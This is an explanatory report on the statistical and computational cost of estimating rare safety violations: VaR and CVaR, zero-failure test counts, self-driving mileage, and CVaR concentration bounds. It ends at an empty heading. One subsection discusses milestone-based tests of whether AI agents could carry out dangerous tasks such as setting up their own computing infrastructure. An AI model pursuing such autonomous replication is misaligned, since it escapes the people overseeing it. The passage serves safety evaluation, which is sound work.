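# The statistical and computational cost of estimating rare constraint violations

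## What counts as a rare constraint violation, and what does it cost to estimate one?

A rare constraint violation is an event that a system must not cause and rarely does, such as a delivery robot injuring a pedestrian or a control program overloading a power line. Anyone who deploys such a system wants to know how often the event will happen, or at least to show that it happens less often than some agreed limit. The rarer the event, the less an ordinary test reveals about it. Much of the relevant statistics comes from insurance, finance, queueing theory and the design of dependable computers. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) note in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that researchers now apply the same methods to autonomous vehicles and assistive robots, to estimate crash or injury rates before the machines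 are used in public.

### A delivery robot and its costs

Many such machines run a policy, a rule that picks an action (or a probability for each action) from the current situation. Reinforcement learning produces policies by trial and error. A training program samples many runs, scores them, and shifts the policy towards actions that scored well. One complete run is an episode. For a delivery robot, an episode is one delivery, from depot to door and back. Each step may earn a reward for progress and may incur a cost for harm, and the costs add up to the episode's cumulative cost, C. Some formulations discount later costs, counting them for less. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) drops the discount when constraining the probability of failure, because a later threat often matters as much as a present one. The robot's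 costs are not discounted either.

The robot incurs a cost of 0 for an uneventful delivery, 5 for a light bump, 10 for a hard bump, and 100 for an injury to a person. Its operator's safety constraint is that the cumulative cost of an episode must not exceed 20. An episode that breaks this constraint is called a violation, or failure. Staff collect the robot after a second bump, which ends the episode, so bumps alone can add up to at most 20 and only an injury takes the total past the limit.

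Real constraints need more careful wording than this. In October 2026 a robot in Tallinn entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell; the city's transport operator said up to nine people were injured. This episode would not violate the constraint "the robot must not strike a person", but it would violate "the robot must not cause an injury" once, or up to nine times if violations were counted by person instead of by episode. After one of its robots smashed the glass of a Chicago bus shelter, Coco Robotics said this was its first collision "with a structure like this" in more than a million miles, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. That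 figure covers one event in a narrow category, per mile and not per delivery, and gives no rate for bumps or injuries.

### Three measures of the same 20 episodes

The table shows the costs of 20 deliveries under two policies, sorted from lowest to highest. An operator could learn little about a real robot from 20 deliveries, so we treat the rows as the complete list of outcomes, all equally likely. This makes injuries unrealistically common under policy A, but the arithmetic is exact and short.

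| Deliveries, cheapest first | Cost of each, policy A | Cost of each, policy B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 to 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 16 to 19 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 |
| Average of all 20 | 6 | 6 |

Policies A and B have the same average cost. Policy A usually gets through without touching anything, while Policy B usually scrapes along walls but never hurts anyone.

The violation probability, p, is the true chance that an episode contains a violation. Under policy A, 5% of deliveries exceed the limit of 20, so p is 5%. Under policy B, p is 0.

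The other two measures need a tail fraction, τ, which is the share of worst episodes under consideration. If τ is 10%, that share is two deliveries out of 20. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest cost that no more than a fraction τ of episodes exceed. Under policy A, five deliveries cost more than 0, which is over the limit of two, and only one costs more than 5, so VaR is 5. Under policy B, VaR is 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst fraction τ of episodes. It is 52.5 for policy A, the average of 100 and 5, and 10 for policy B, where the two worst deliveries both cost 10.

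| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 6 | 6 |
| p, chance of a cost above 20 | 5% | 0 |
| VaR at τ = 10% | 5 | 10 |
| CVaR at τ = 10% | 52.5 | 10 |

VaR ranks the policy that injures people as the safer of the two. If the injury cost 1,000 instead of 100, VaR would stay at 5 and CVaR would rise to 502.5. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) describes this insensitivity to the size of extreme losses as both a defect and a merit. It can hide enormous losses, but it also makes VaR easier to estimate stably and largely unaffected by errors in a poor model of the extreme tail, which do carry over into CVaR.

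The worst fraction does not always contain a whole number of episodes. At τ = 7.5% the tail holds one and a half deliveries, so CVaR takes all of the injury and half of one light bump: (100 + 2.5) / 1.5, or about 68.3. A single formula covers every case:

CVaR = the minimum over u of [ u + (average of max(C − u, 0)) / τ ]

VaR is a value of u that attains the minimum. For policy A at τ = 10%, set u to 5. Only the injury exceeds 5, by 95, so the average excess over the 20 deliveries is 4.75. Dividing by 0.1 gives 47.5, and adding u gives 52.5, as before. Chow and colleagues build their training algorithms on this form because a program can adjust u and the policy together without first sorting the episodes.

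Papers differ in which end of the distribution the CVaR symbol refers to, so readers should check each paper's definition. Sarykalin and colleagues use α for a confidence level, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to τ = 0.1. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses its symbol for the worst share itself, as this report does with τ. Chow and colleagues use α both ways, since their formula averages the worst 1 − α of losses but the next sentence describes the worst α.

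### What an average-cost constraint can miss

A chance constraint requires the violation probability to be at most some tolerated value, p0. This is equivalent to a limit on VaR with τ set to p0. Suppose the operator tolerates violations in 10% of deliveries. Policy A passes because its p is 5% or, equivalently, because its VaR of 5 is below the limit of 20. If the operator instead requires CVaR to be at most 20, policy A fails by a wide margin. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a policy that satisfies the CVaR constraint always satisfies the matching chance constraint, so the CVaR constraint is stricter. The better choice for the robot depends on whether violations differ in severity. Chow and colleagues find VaR particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure state, such as a collision with an obstacle. An insurer, whose payout depends on the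 size of each accident, would care more about CVaR.

Most safe reinforcement learning methods instead constrain the average cumulative cost, and any limit on that average that allows policy B also allows policy A. The problem gets worse as the injury gets rarer. Under the robot's cost function, an injury once in a million deliveries adds 0.0001 to the average cost, the same as one extra light bump in 50,000 deliveries. An operator would not notice such a small change in the average.

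CVaR helps with this only if τ is small enough. At τ = 1%, the same injury adds about 0.01 to CVaR, which is a hundred times more than it adds to the average but still very little compared with the bumps. For a one-in-a-million injury to have a large effect on CVaR, the operator has to lower τ towards one in a million. Only a small fraction of the observations then contributes to the estimate, as *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) notes of the far tail in general.

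Some experimental evidence suggests that a lower average cost does not always mean less danger, though the evidence is weaker than the argument. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven training methods on a mobile robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. RCPO, an earlier method that constrains the average, had the lowest average cost at 1.17 and collided in 4.0% of runs. The paper's own method, which constrains CVaR, had a higher average cost of 1.52 but collided in 1.7%. This is what the argument predicts, but the reported spread on each collision rate is 4.9 percentage points, so the difference could easily be noise.

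The cost function in that experiment adds one point for every step the robot spends too close to an obstacle, and a collision ends the episode, so a robot that crashes early collects few points. CVaR of that cost would fail to capture an early crash, just as the average does, because the crash would not rank among the high-cost episodes. Even with a tail measure, the cost function must still reflect how harmful each outcome is.

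### The tolerated probability and the error probability

Suppose a regulator tolerates one injury in 1,000 deliveries, and after a successful test the operator announces "95% confidence that p is at most 0.001". Newcomers often confuse the two probabilities in this announcement.

The tolerated violation probability, p0 = 0.001, is a standard for the policy. The robot's true violation probability, p, is fixed but unknown, and it either meets the standard or does not. The error probability, δ = 0.05, limits the chance, over the random draw of test episodes, that the test gives a false guarantee. If p is 0.002, most samples of a suitable size will contain enough injuries to show that the robot fails the standard, but a few will not. A test with δ = 0.05 certifies such a robot at most 5% of the time. Geng and Xie (2019) make the same distinction, using the letters ε and β, in *Data-driven Decision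 Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, a review of optimization under chance constraints.

According to the announcement, at least 99.9% of deliveries end safely. The 95% is the confidence level, 1 − δ, not the share of safe deliveries. Reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would not make deliveries safer, but it would make a false certificate less likely and the test longer.

*Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025) describes confidence as a probability over repeated samplings, so it is a mistake to read 95% as the chance that this particular robot is safe. That chance also depends on which robots the manufacturer submits for testing. If it submitted only unsafe robots, at most 5% would pass, all of them wrongly.

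### Why error must be relative to p

A tester who runs some deliveries and sees no injury will estimate p as 0. That estimate is within 0.001 of the true value whether p is one in ten thousand or one in a billion, so accuracy to within 0.001 is not enough to tell these rates apart. For a fleet that makes a million deliveries a day, the first rate means 100 injuries a day and the second means one injury in about three years.

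Bai and colleagues therefore ask that an estimate fall within a stated fraction of p, say within 10% of it, with high probability. By that standard an estimate of 0 is always off by 100%. The usual summary is the relative error, an estimate's standard error divided by the quantity estimated. If a tester runs n independent episodes and reports the share with violations, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the formula that *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) uses to judge plain sampling:

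relative error = √((1 − p) / (np))

For a fixed number of episodes n, the standard error falls as p shrinks, but the relative error rises. With 10,000 episodes and p = one in ten thousand, the standard error is about 0.0001 and the relative error is about 100%. At p = one in a billion, the standard error falls to about 0.0000003, while the relative error rises to more than 30,000%. To keep the relative error constant, n must grow roughly in proportion to 1/p.

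Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran into the same difficulty when they estimated how often a small language model would produce a particular word or word fragment. Plain sampling almost always returns 0 for such events, so it cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They score an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

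which is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two. The score is lopsided in a way that suits safety work. An estimate a thousand times too high scores about 6, and one a thousand times too low scores about 992. At q = 0 it has no value at all, and since many of their methods did return 0, Wu and Hilton had to adjust the outputs before they could score them.

### Episodes, computation and lost performance

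Estimating or limiting a rare violation has three recurring costs. The first is running episodes. A real delivery takes time and puts a robot among people, and Geng and Xie mention medical experiments and NASA tests in which one data point can take months or be very expensive.

Estimation also takes computation. A simulator avoids the need for real street deliveries, but running each episode still takes processor time. Exact calculation doesn't offer a general shortcut. Geng and Xie point out that calculating a violation probability involves integrating over many uncertain quantities at once, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

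The third is performance lost to caution. An operator who cannot measure p well may slow the robot down, send it on long detours or refuse deliveries after dark. Geng and Xie call a solution conservative when its violation probability is far below the tolerated level or its objective is far worse than the best attainable.

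## How many trials does it take to measure or rule out a small violation probability?

An operator whose robot has made n deliveries without injuring anyone has some evidence that p is small. If every delivery has the same violation probability p, and no delivery affects another, the chance that all n end safely is

(1 − p)^n

A robot with p = 0.001 has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 deliveries without an injury, so a clean record of that length does little to rule such a robot out. Its chance of getting through 3,000 is only 5%. The tester therefore chooses an error probability δ and rejects every value of p under which a clean record would have had a chance below δ. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)^n = δ, so

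upper limit on p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

After n trials with no violations, the upper confidence limit on the violation probability is almost exactly ln(1/δ)/n when n is large. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(20) is about 2.996, so the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. An operator who wants to certify at most one injury in 1,000 deliveries needs 2,995 deliveries without an injury, and certifying at most one in a million takes about 3 million. These counts assume no prior knowledge about the robot, which can reduce them.

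Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% increases the required number of trials from 3 million to 6.9 million, whereas lowering the tolerated violation probability tenfold increases it tenfold.

A test that allows no failures also rejects many robots that meet the standard. Suppose a robot's true p is one in 3 million, a third of the one-in-a-million standard. It still has a 63% chance of injuring someone during the 3 million test deliveries and so failing the test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a p nearly 60 times lower than the standard.

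### Tests that contain a failure

One failure does not make a test useless, but it raises the limit. The tester now rejects every p under which a record with at most one failure would have had a chance below δ. The limit solves

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = δ

which at 95% confidence gives about 4.7/n. The same method works for any number of failures k: find the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures equals δ. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934, and the result bears their names.

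| Failures in n episodes | 95% upper limit on p | Episodes needed to certify one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million |

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses Clopper-Pearson limits to test reinforcement-learning policies from a vendor when the buyer can observe what a policy does but cannot inspect how it works. The paper rejects the more familiar interval based on the normal distribution because it is unreliable when p is near 0. If the sample contains no failures, that interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the policy never fails.

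In this study, an episode fails if the policy exceeds its safety limit or does not complete its task, so a policy cannot look safe by ending episodes early. One simulated car exceeded the safety limit in 3.7% of episodes and did not complete the task in 10.1%, for a combined failure rate of 13.7%.

To certify a failure probability of at most 5% at 90% confidence, a tester needs 45 episodes if none fails. With one failure the number is 77, with ten it is 306, and with 100 it is 2,275. The count grows because a policy that fails more often has a true rate closer to the limit, and the tester has to tell the two apart. For small p, a rough formula is

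n ≈ p × (z / (p0 − p))²

where z is 1.28 for 90% confidence and 1.645 for 95%. The random scatter in an observed failure rate shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving the gap between p and p0 takes about four times as many episodes. The counts from GS and colleagues follow this pattern. With 20 failures in 538 episodes, the observed rate is 1.3 percentage points below the limit. With 100 failures in 2,275, it is 0.6 points below.

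One of GS and colleagues' policies, which drove a simulated car, failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes. It did not pass because the upper limit on its failure probability, 5.1%, was above the maximum allowed. This was partly because they tested each policy under nine levels of sensor and motor noise and wanted all nine guarantees to hold together. They therefore divided the 10% error probability by nine, which raised every upper limit. If they had tested the policy under only one noise level, the same results would have given an upper limit of about 4.9%, and it would have passed.

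They also suggest starting small and adding episodes only while certification still looks feasible. This saves effort, but the ordinary Clopper-Pearson guarantee assumes that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. Suppose a tester runs 45 episodes and certifies the policy if none fails. If exactly one fails, the tester extends the test to 77 episodes and certifies if there are no more failures. A policy just over the 5% limit would then pass about 14.5% of the time, rather than 10%. A tester who checks the results along the way needs a stricter limit at each check.

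### What it costs to measure p

Showing that p is below a limit is cheaper than finding out what p is. Solving the relative-error formula from the previous section for n gives, when p is small,

n ≈ 1 / (p r²)

where r is the relative error the tester will accept. At p = one in a million and r = 10%, n is 100 million, against 3 million for a clean test that rules out the same rate. The expected number of failures, np, is 1/r², which here is 100 whatever the value of p. A tester who wants 10% accuracy has to wait for about 100 violations, and with a rare violation that wait is most of the cost.

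Testing in a simulator is safer but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error*, calculate that estimating a violation probability of one in a million to within 1% of its value would take 10 billion simulations. When they ran 10,000 direct simulations of an automatic braking system, none ended in a crash.

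### The driving calculation

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this kind of arithmetic to self-driving cars. It treated each mile as an independent trial with a fixed chance of failure. The benchmark was American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles a fleet would have to drive, all at 95% confidence.

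| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a rate 20% below the human one is lower, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

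The 275 million miles come from the rule of three. The 8.8 billion miles are the distance expected to produce (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, the number needed for a 95% interval that extends no more than 20% either side of the estimate. The 11 billion miles in the bottom row come from the formula for telling p from p0, with a larger z. With the usual z of 1.645, about 5 billion miles would be enough, but a fleet that was 20% safer would fail the test half the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

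Kalra and Paddock call these results optimistic because the calculation treats the human rate as known and constant. Drivers underreport injuries and crashes, and the American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. The calculation also assumes that the vehicle stays the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange in which the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini describes the argument as "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". Strictly speaking, a company that updates its software or moves into a new city has started collecting miles on a different system.

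### What 271 million driverless miles can resolve

The fleets are now much larger than Kalra and Paddock imagined. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's total at the end of 2025 at 170.7 million, so the fleet drove roughly 100 million miles in half a year. At that pace it would have passed 275 million miles in July, but reaching 8.8 billion would take more than 40 years.

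Waymo has driven enough miles to measure its injury crash rate well. It reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, an 82% reduction. Waymo's rate is based on about 180 crashes, which gives a relative error of around 7%. The benchmark is less certain than the crash count because Waymo raised it to allow for the 32% of human injury crashes that it assumes go unreported to the police, and says it cannot easily put a confidence interval on that correction. Without the correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

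Crashes with a serious injury or a death are rarer. The published percentages imply that Waymo had about three, where human drivers would have had about 58. With three events, the 95% upper limit on the expected number is about 7.8, so even at that limit Waymo's rate would be about 87% below the benchmark, if the benchmark is right. Three events are too few to estimate the difference much more precisely.

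Peer-reviewed studies covering fewer miles also found reductions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes two by Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury. The second covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found an 85% reduction for suspected serious injuries. Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing*, a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers in general.

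It is still unresolved whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers, because Waymo's main comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries and the mileage is too small to settle the question. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the human rate of 1.09. With one death, the limit would be 1.75. The national rate is also a poor comparison for this fleet because it includes motorcycles and every kind of road, while Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts raise a related caution: the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

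Breaking the record into smaller groups brings back the problem of small samples. Waymo lists no serious crashes in Atlanta, a reduction of 100%, but the fleet had driven only 8.6 million miles there. The rule of three therefore gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human benchmark of 0.22. Los Angeles also had no serious crashes, but over 67.1 million miles, so its upper limit of 0.045 is well below the benchmark there of 0.15. Waymo had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, against an expected 13, and does not mark the difference as statistically significant.

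### Testing a task one milestone at a time

Some violations require a chain of steps, and a tester can check each step separately. Developers of AI agents do this to find out whether an agent could complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. They divide the task into milestones and let the agent attempt each one several times from a prepared starting state. They want to rule out the agent's success, so a clean record is one in which the agent fails every time.

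In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten tries at each of four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* to ask what such a record implies about an agent that keeps trying. They want 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the whole task is at most 1%, and they count each try at a milestone as one attempt.

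The 40 failures rule out any set of success probabilities that would have made 40 failures less than 2.5% likely. Among the rest, the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is greatest when each has a success probability of 8.81%, because (1 − 0.0881)^40 is about 2.5%. The chance of passing all four is then 0.0881⁴, or about one in 16,600. A tester who ran only the complete task would need about 61,000 runs, all of them failures, to establish the same limit.

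How many attempts this certifies depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- If each failure sends it back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts such a streak can begin in at most B − 3 places, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴. That stays below 1% up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends the figure to 185.
- If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total. With 10 attempts the chance is about 0.8%, and with 11 it is about 1.2%, so the same record certifies only 10 attempts.

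An agent that can save its work is therefore much harder to clear than one that cannot, even if both produced identical test results.

The calculation assumes that the prepared states represent deployment. The agent's chance of passing a milestone, after any history of earlier attempts, must never exceed its chance in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption and say that the tests do not check it. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the states it reaches by itself are easier to continue from than the prepared ones. They also cite a 2024 study by Højmark and colleagues reporting that milestone-based estimates can understate how often an agent completes the whole task. The calculation would also be invalid if the agent could reach the goal without passing every milestone.

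The assumption also fails when the milestones share a hidden cause. Suppose that in 1% of campaigns something about the set-up lets the agent pass every milestone, and in the other 99% the agent passes none. Testing two milestones, each in fresh campaigns, would give a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying those rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing both, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

Multiplying small probabilities is just as risky within a single episode. Innes and Ramamoorthy describe an obstacle detector that misses an obstacle in 1% of images and causes a crash if it misses the obstacle in 20 consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But glare that hides a pedestrian in one image will probably hide them in the next. If each miss made the next one 90% likely, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about one in 740.

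### When episodes are not independent

The rule of three breaks down in a similar way when failures cluster across episodes. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several reasons why failures might cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes, and a first failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next one more likely.

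Their model has two unknowns: the overall probability of failure, p, and the probability that an episode fails when the one before it failed, which can be called λ. With λ = 0.9, failures arrive in streaks that average ten episodes. For the same overall p, new streaks must then begin only a tenth as often as independent failures would, so a long clean record is easier to get by luck. For small p its probability is about

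(1 − p(1 − λ))^n

The record is therefore equivalent to only n(1 − λ) independent episodes. The operator's 3,000 clean deliveries count as 300, and the 95% upper limit on p rises from 0.1% to 1%. The operator can't estimate λ from a clean record, because it has no failures whose spacing could be studied, and so needs some other reason to believe that λ is small.

Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes conservative even when episodes are dependent. Whether it is depends on how the episodes are related, what the test produced and what the assessor believed beforehand. It is safer to design the test so that failures are unlikely to cluster. GS and colleagues reset their simulator before every episode and draw new starting conditions and noise. A street test cannot be reset this way, but the operator can spread the deliveries over many days, neighbourhoods and robots. Three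 thousand deliveries in one dry week share the same weather and most of the same traffic, so even if all of them end safely, they cannot rule out an injury that happens only on ice.

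## How many episodes does an estimate of CVaR need?

Estimating CVaR is harder than counting violations because the tester has to learn both how often the worst episodes happen and how severe they are from the few that occur in the test.

### Averaging the worst episodes

To estimate CVaR from n test episodes with costs C₁ to Cₙ, a tester puts sample averages into the formula from the first section:

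estimated CVaR = the minimum over u of [ u + (sum of max(Cᵢ − u, 0)) / (τn) ]

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (Kolla, Prashanth and colleagues, 2018) computes the estimate by setting u to the sample's VaR. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2023) proves that this estimate is the average of the τn worst outcomes, with the last one counted in part if τn is not a whole number. The second paper uses rewards, so its worst outcomes are the lowest; the results below are restated for costs.

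With 10,000 deliveries and τ = 0.1%, the estimate is the average of the ten highest costs. The other 9,990 deliveries only help identify those ten. With 500 deliveries, τn is one half, so the estimate is the highest cost observed.

An average of only ten costs is an unreliable estimate of CVaR. Suppose a robot injures someone in one delivery out of 2,000, at a cost of 100, and that hard bumps costing 10 make up the rest of the worst 0.1% of deliveries. The true CVaR, which is the average cost of that worst 0.1%, is 55. A test of 10,000 deliveries estimates it by averaging the ten highest costs. Such a test will contain five injuries on average, but about one test in eight will contain two or fewer, and the estimate will then be 28 or less.

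The estimate also tends to be too low. It is computed with whichever u gives the smallest value on the sample, and the average of those minimums over many samples cannot exceed the true minimum.

### Costs with a known maximum

Suppose the cost C of an episode is at most B. Most guarantees for CVaR then rely on a bound on how far the average excess over VaR, max(C − VaR, 0), can be from its true value when it is estimated from n episodes.

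A crude argument uses only the range. Each excess lies between 0 and B, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard concentration bound, keeps the average within B√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The CVaR formula divides this average by τ, and the error becomes

(B/τ) × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

This ignores the fact that nearly every excess is 0. Only a fraction τ of episodes cost more than VaR, so the variance of the excess is at most τB². Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account and limits the error of the average to about B√(2τ ln(1/δ)/n). Dividing by τ now gives

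B × √(2 ln(1/δ) / (τn))

The error grows as 1/√τ instead of 1/τ, and n appears only in the product τn, the number of episodes in the tail. A full proof must also account for the error in VaR, which the tester has to estimate from the same data. This increases the constants but doesn't change the rate.

Brown published the first guarantee of this kind in 2007. As Pariente and Indelman (2025) restate it in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, the true CVaR exceeds the estimate by more than

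B × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (τn))

with probability at most δ. For an error in the other direction, an estimate that is too high, Brown had only the 1/τ rate, which Wang and Gao improved to 1/√τ in 2010. Wang and colleagues cover both directions at once, with an error of at most

B × [ √(3 ln(2/δ) / (τn)) + 15 ln(2/δ) / (τn) ]

Brown's theorem applies only to continuous costs, and Wang and colleagues think that Wang and Gao's proof requires the same condition. The delivery robot's costs of 0, 5, 10 and 100 are not continuous. This matters little in practice for an upper limit, because the tester can make the costs continuous by adding a tiny random amount to each, which barely changes CVaR. The theorem of Wang and colleagues applies even when costs are not continuous.

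The table gives the number of episodes that each formula requires to estimate CVaR to within a tenth of B with 95% confidence.

| Formula | τ = 10% | τ = 1% | τ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range only (1/τ) | 15,000 | 1.5 million | 150 million |
| Brown (1/√τ) | 20,500 | 205,000 | 2.05 million |
| Wang and colleagues (1/√τ) | 20,700 | 207,000 | 2.07 million |

At τ = 10%, the crude formula gives the smallest number of episodes because it has better constants. At τ = 0.1%, it gives more than 70 times as many as the other two formulas.

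The constants are less reliable than the rates. The proof by Wang and colleagues (May 2023 version) bounds two error terms of similar size, but the theorem's main term includes only one of them. Including both would multiply their episode counts by about 2.3. A normal approximation would give only about 27,000 episodes at τ = 1%, but it guarantees nothing for a finite sample.

No method could do much better than that for every cost between 0 and 100. Suppose one robot injures someone in 1% of deliveries and another does so in 0.9%, where an injury costs 100 and all other deliveries cost nothing. At τ = 1% their CVaRs are 100 and 90. Telling the robots apart means distinguishing an injury rate of 1% from one of 0.9%, which takes about 24,000 deliveries by the formula in the previous section. Wang and colleagues use a general version of this pair to show that the 1/√τ rate is the best possible.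 These counts are for one fixed policy; a program that is still learning its policy needs more data.

### Shifting the whole distribution

*Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) instead obtains an upper limit by finding the worst distribution of costs that is still compatible with the data and calculating that distribution's CVaR.

1. For every cost x, the tester records the share of test episodes that cost more than x.
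2. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality limits how far these shares can be from the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, for δ up to 0.5, the true share exceeds the recorded share by no more than ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), at every x simultaneously.
3. The tester adds ε to every recorded share, for all costs below B. This amounts to deleting the cheapest fraction ε of the test episodes and replacing them with episodes that cost B.
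4. The tester calculates the CVaR of the altered sample. High costs are at least as common in it as they are in reality, so its CVaR is at least as high as the true one.

Pariente and Indelman rewrite the result in a form that is easier to read. When τ is larger than ε,

upper limit = (ε/τ) × B + (1 − ε/τ) × (estimated CVaR at tail fraction τ − ε)

When τ is no larger than ε, the upper limit is B.

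With 10,000 deliveries and 95% confidence, ε is 1.22%. At τ = 5%, invented episodes costing B make up 24% of the tail. At τ = 1%, they fill the whole tail, so the limit is B whatever happened in the test. The observed costs begin to affect the limit only after about 15,000 deliveries at τ = 1%, or 1.5 million at τ = 0.1%.

The method is wasteful far out in the tail because it allows the same error ε at every cost. If 1% of deliveries cost more than some x, the observed share in 10,000 deliveries typically differs from 1% by only 0.1 percentage points, a twelfth of ε.

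Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper limit on CVaR is tighter when τ is larger or when the observed costs are high, since replacing an episode that cost 80 with one that costs 100 changes little. They report that it was significantly tighter than Brown's in most of their experiments, although it can be looser in some cases. It also works for costs that are not continuous and does not require a minimum cost.

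The original paper mistakenly stated that the upper limit does not depend on B, the assumed maximum. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, which states that the limit does not depend on the assumed minimum. The mistake matters for safety work because the original paper went on to recommend the method for costs whose maximum is large and rarely reached, and B raises the limit most for those costs.

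### Using episodes from a simulator

The same construction works when the episodes don't come from the real system. Pariente and Indelman use a substitute cost distribution, such as one from a simulator, and assume that for every x the real share of episodes costing more than x exceeds the substitute's share by at most a known gap g. The formula above then applies with g in place of ε and the substitute's exact CVaR in place of the estimate. The limit of Thomas and Learned-Miller is the special case in which the substitute is the observed sample and g comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality.

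If the tester has only n simulated episodes, the two gaps add up. Suppose g is 0.2% and the tester simulates a million deliveries, so that ε is 0.12%. At τ = 1%, the limit puts a weight of 32% on B. More simulation can lower this weight towards 20% but not below it, because g, the gap between the simulator and the street, remains. If g were 1% or more, no amount of simulation would bring the limit below B.

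The formula needs a value for g, and finding one can take as much data as the simulator was meant to save. In their experiment, Pariente and Indelman replaced a mixture of five bell curves with a single bell curve and restricted both to values between −1 and 1. Calculating the limits on CVaR from the simpler distribution was about three times faster than estimating CVaR from the original. But they measured the gap by sampling from both distributions, which requires access to the original. They also used τ = 20%, where a small gap has little effect on the limits.

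They also allow the gap to vary with the cost, which would suit a simulator that reproduces light bumps accurately and injuries poorly, or the reverse. An upper limit on CVaR depends on the simulator's accuracy at high costs, where real data to compare it with is scarcest.

*Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) applies these limits to planning for robots that can only partly observe their surroundings. The planner evaluates each action in a simplified model that takes little compute, and discards those that the limits show to be worse than another action. It can then run the more compute-intensive simulations only for the remaining actions. Discarding actions this way is easier than certifying safety, because a loose limit only makes the planner discard fewer of them.

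### Costs with no known maximum

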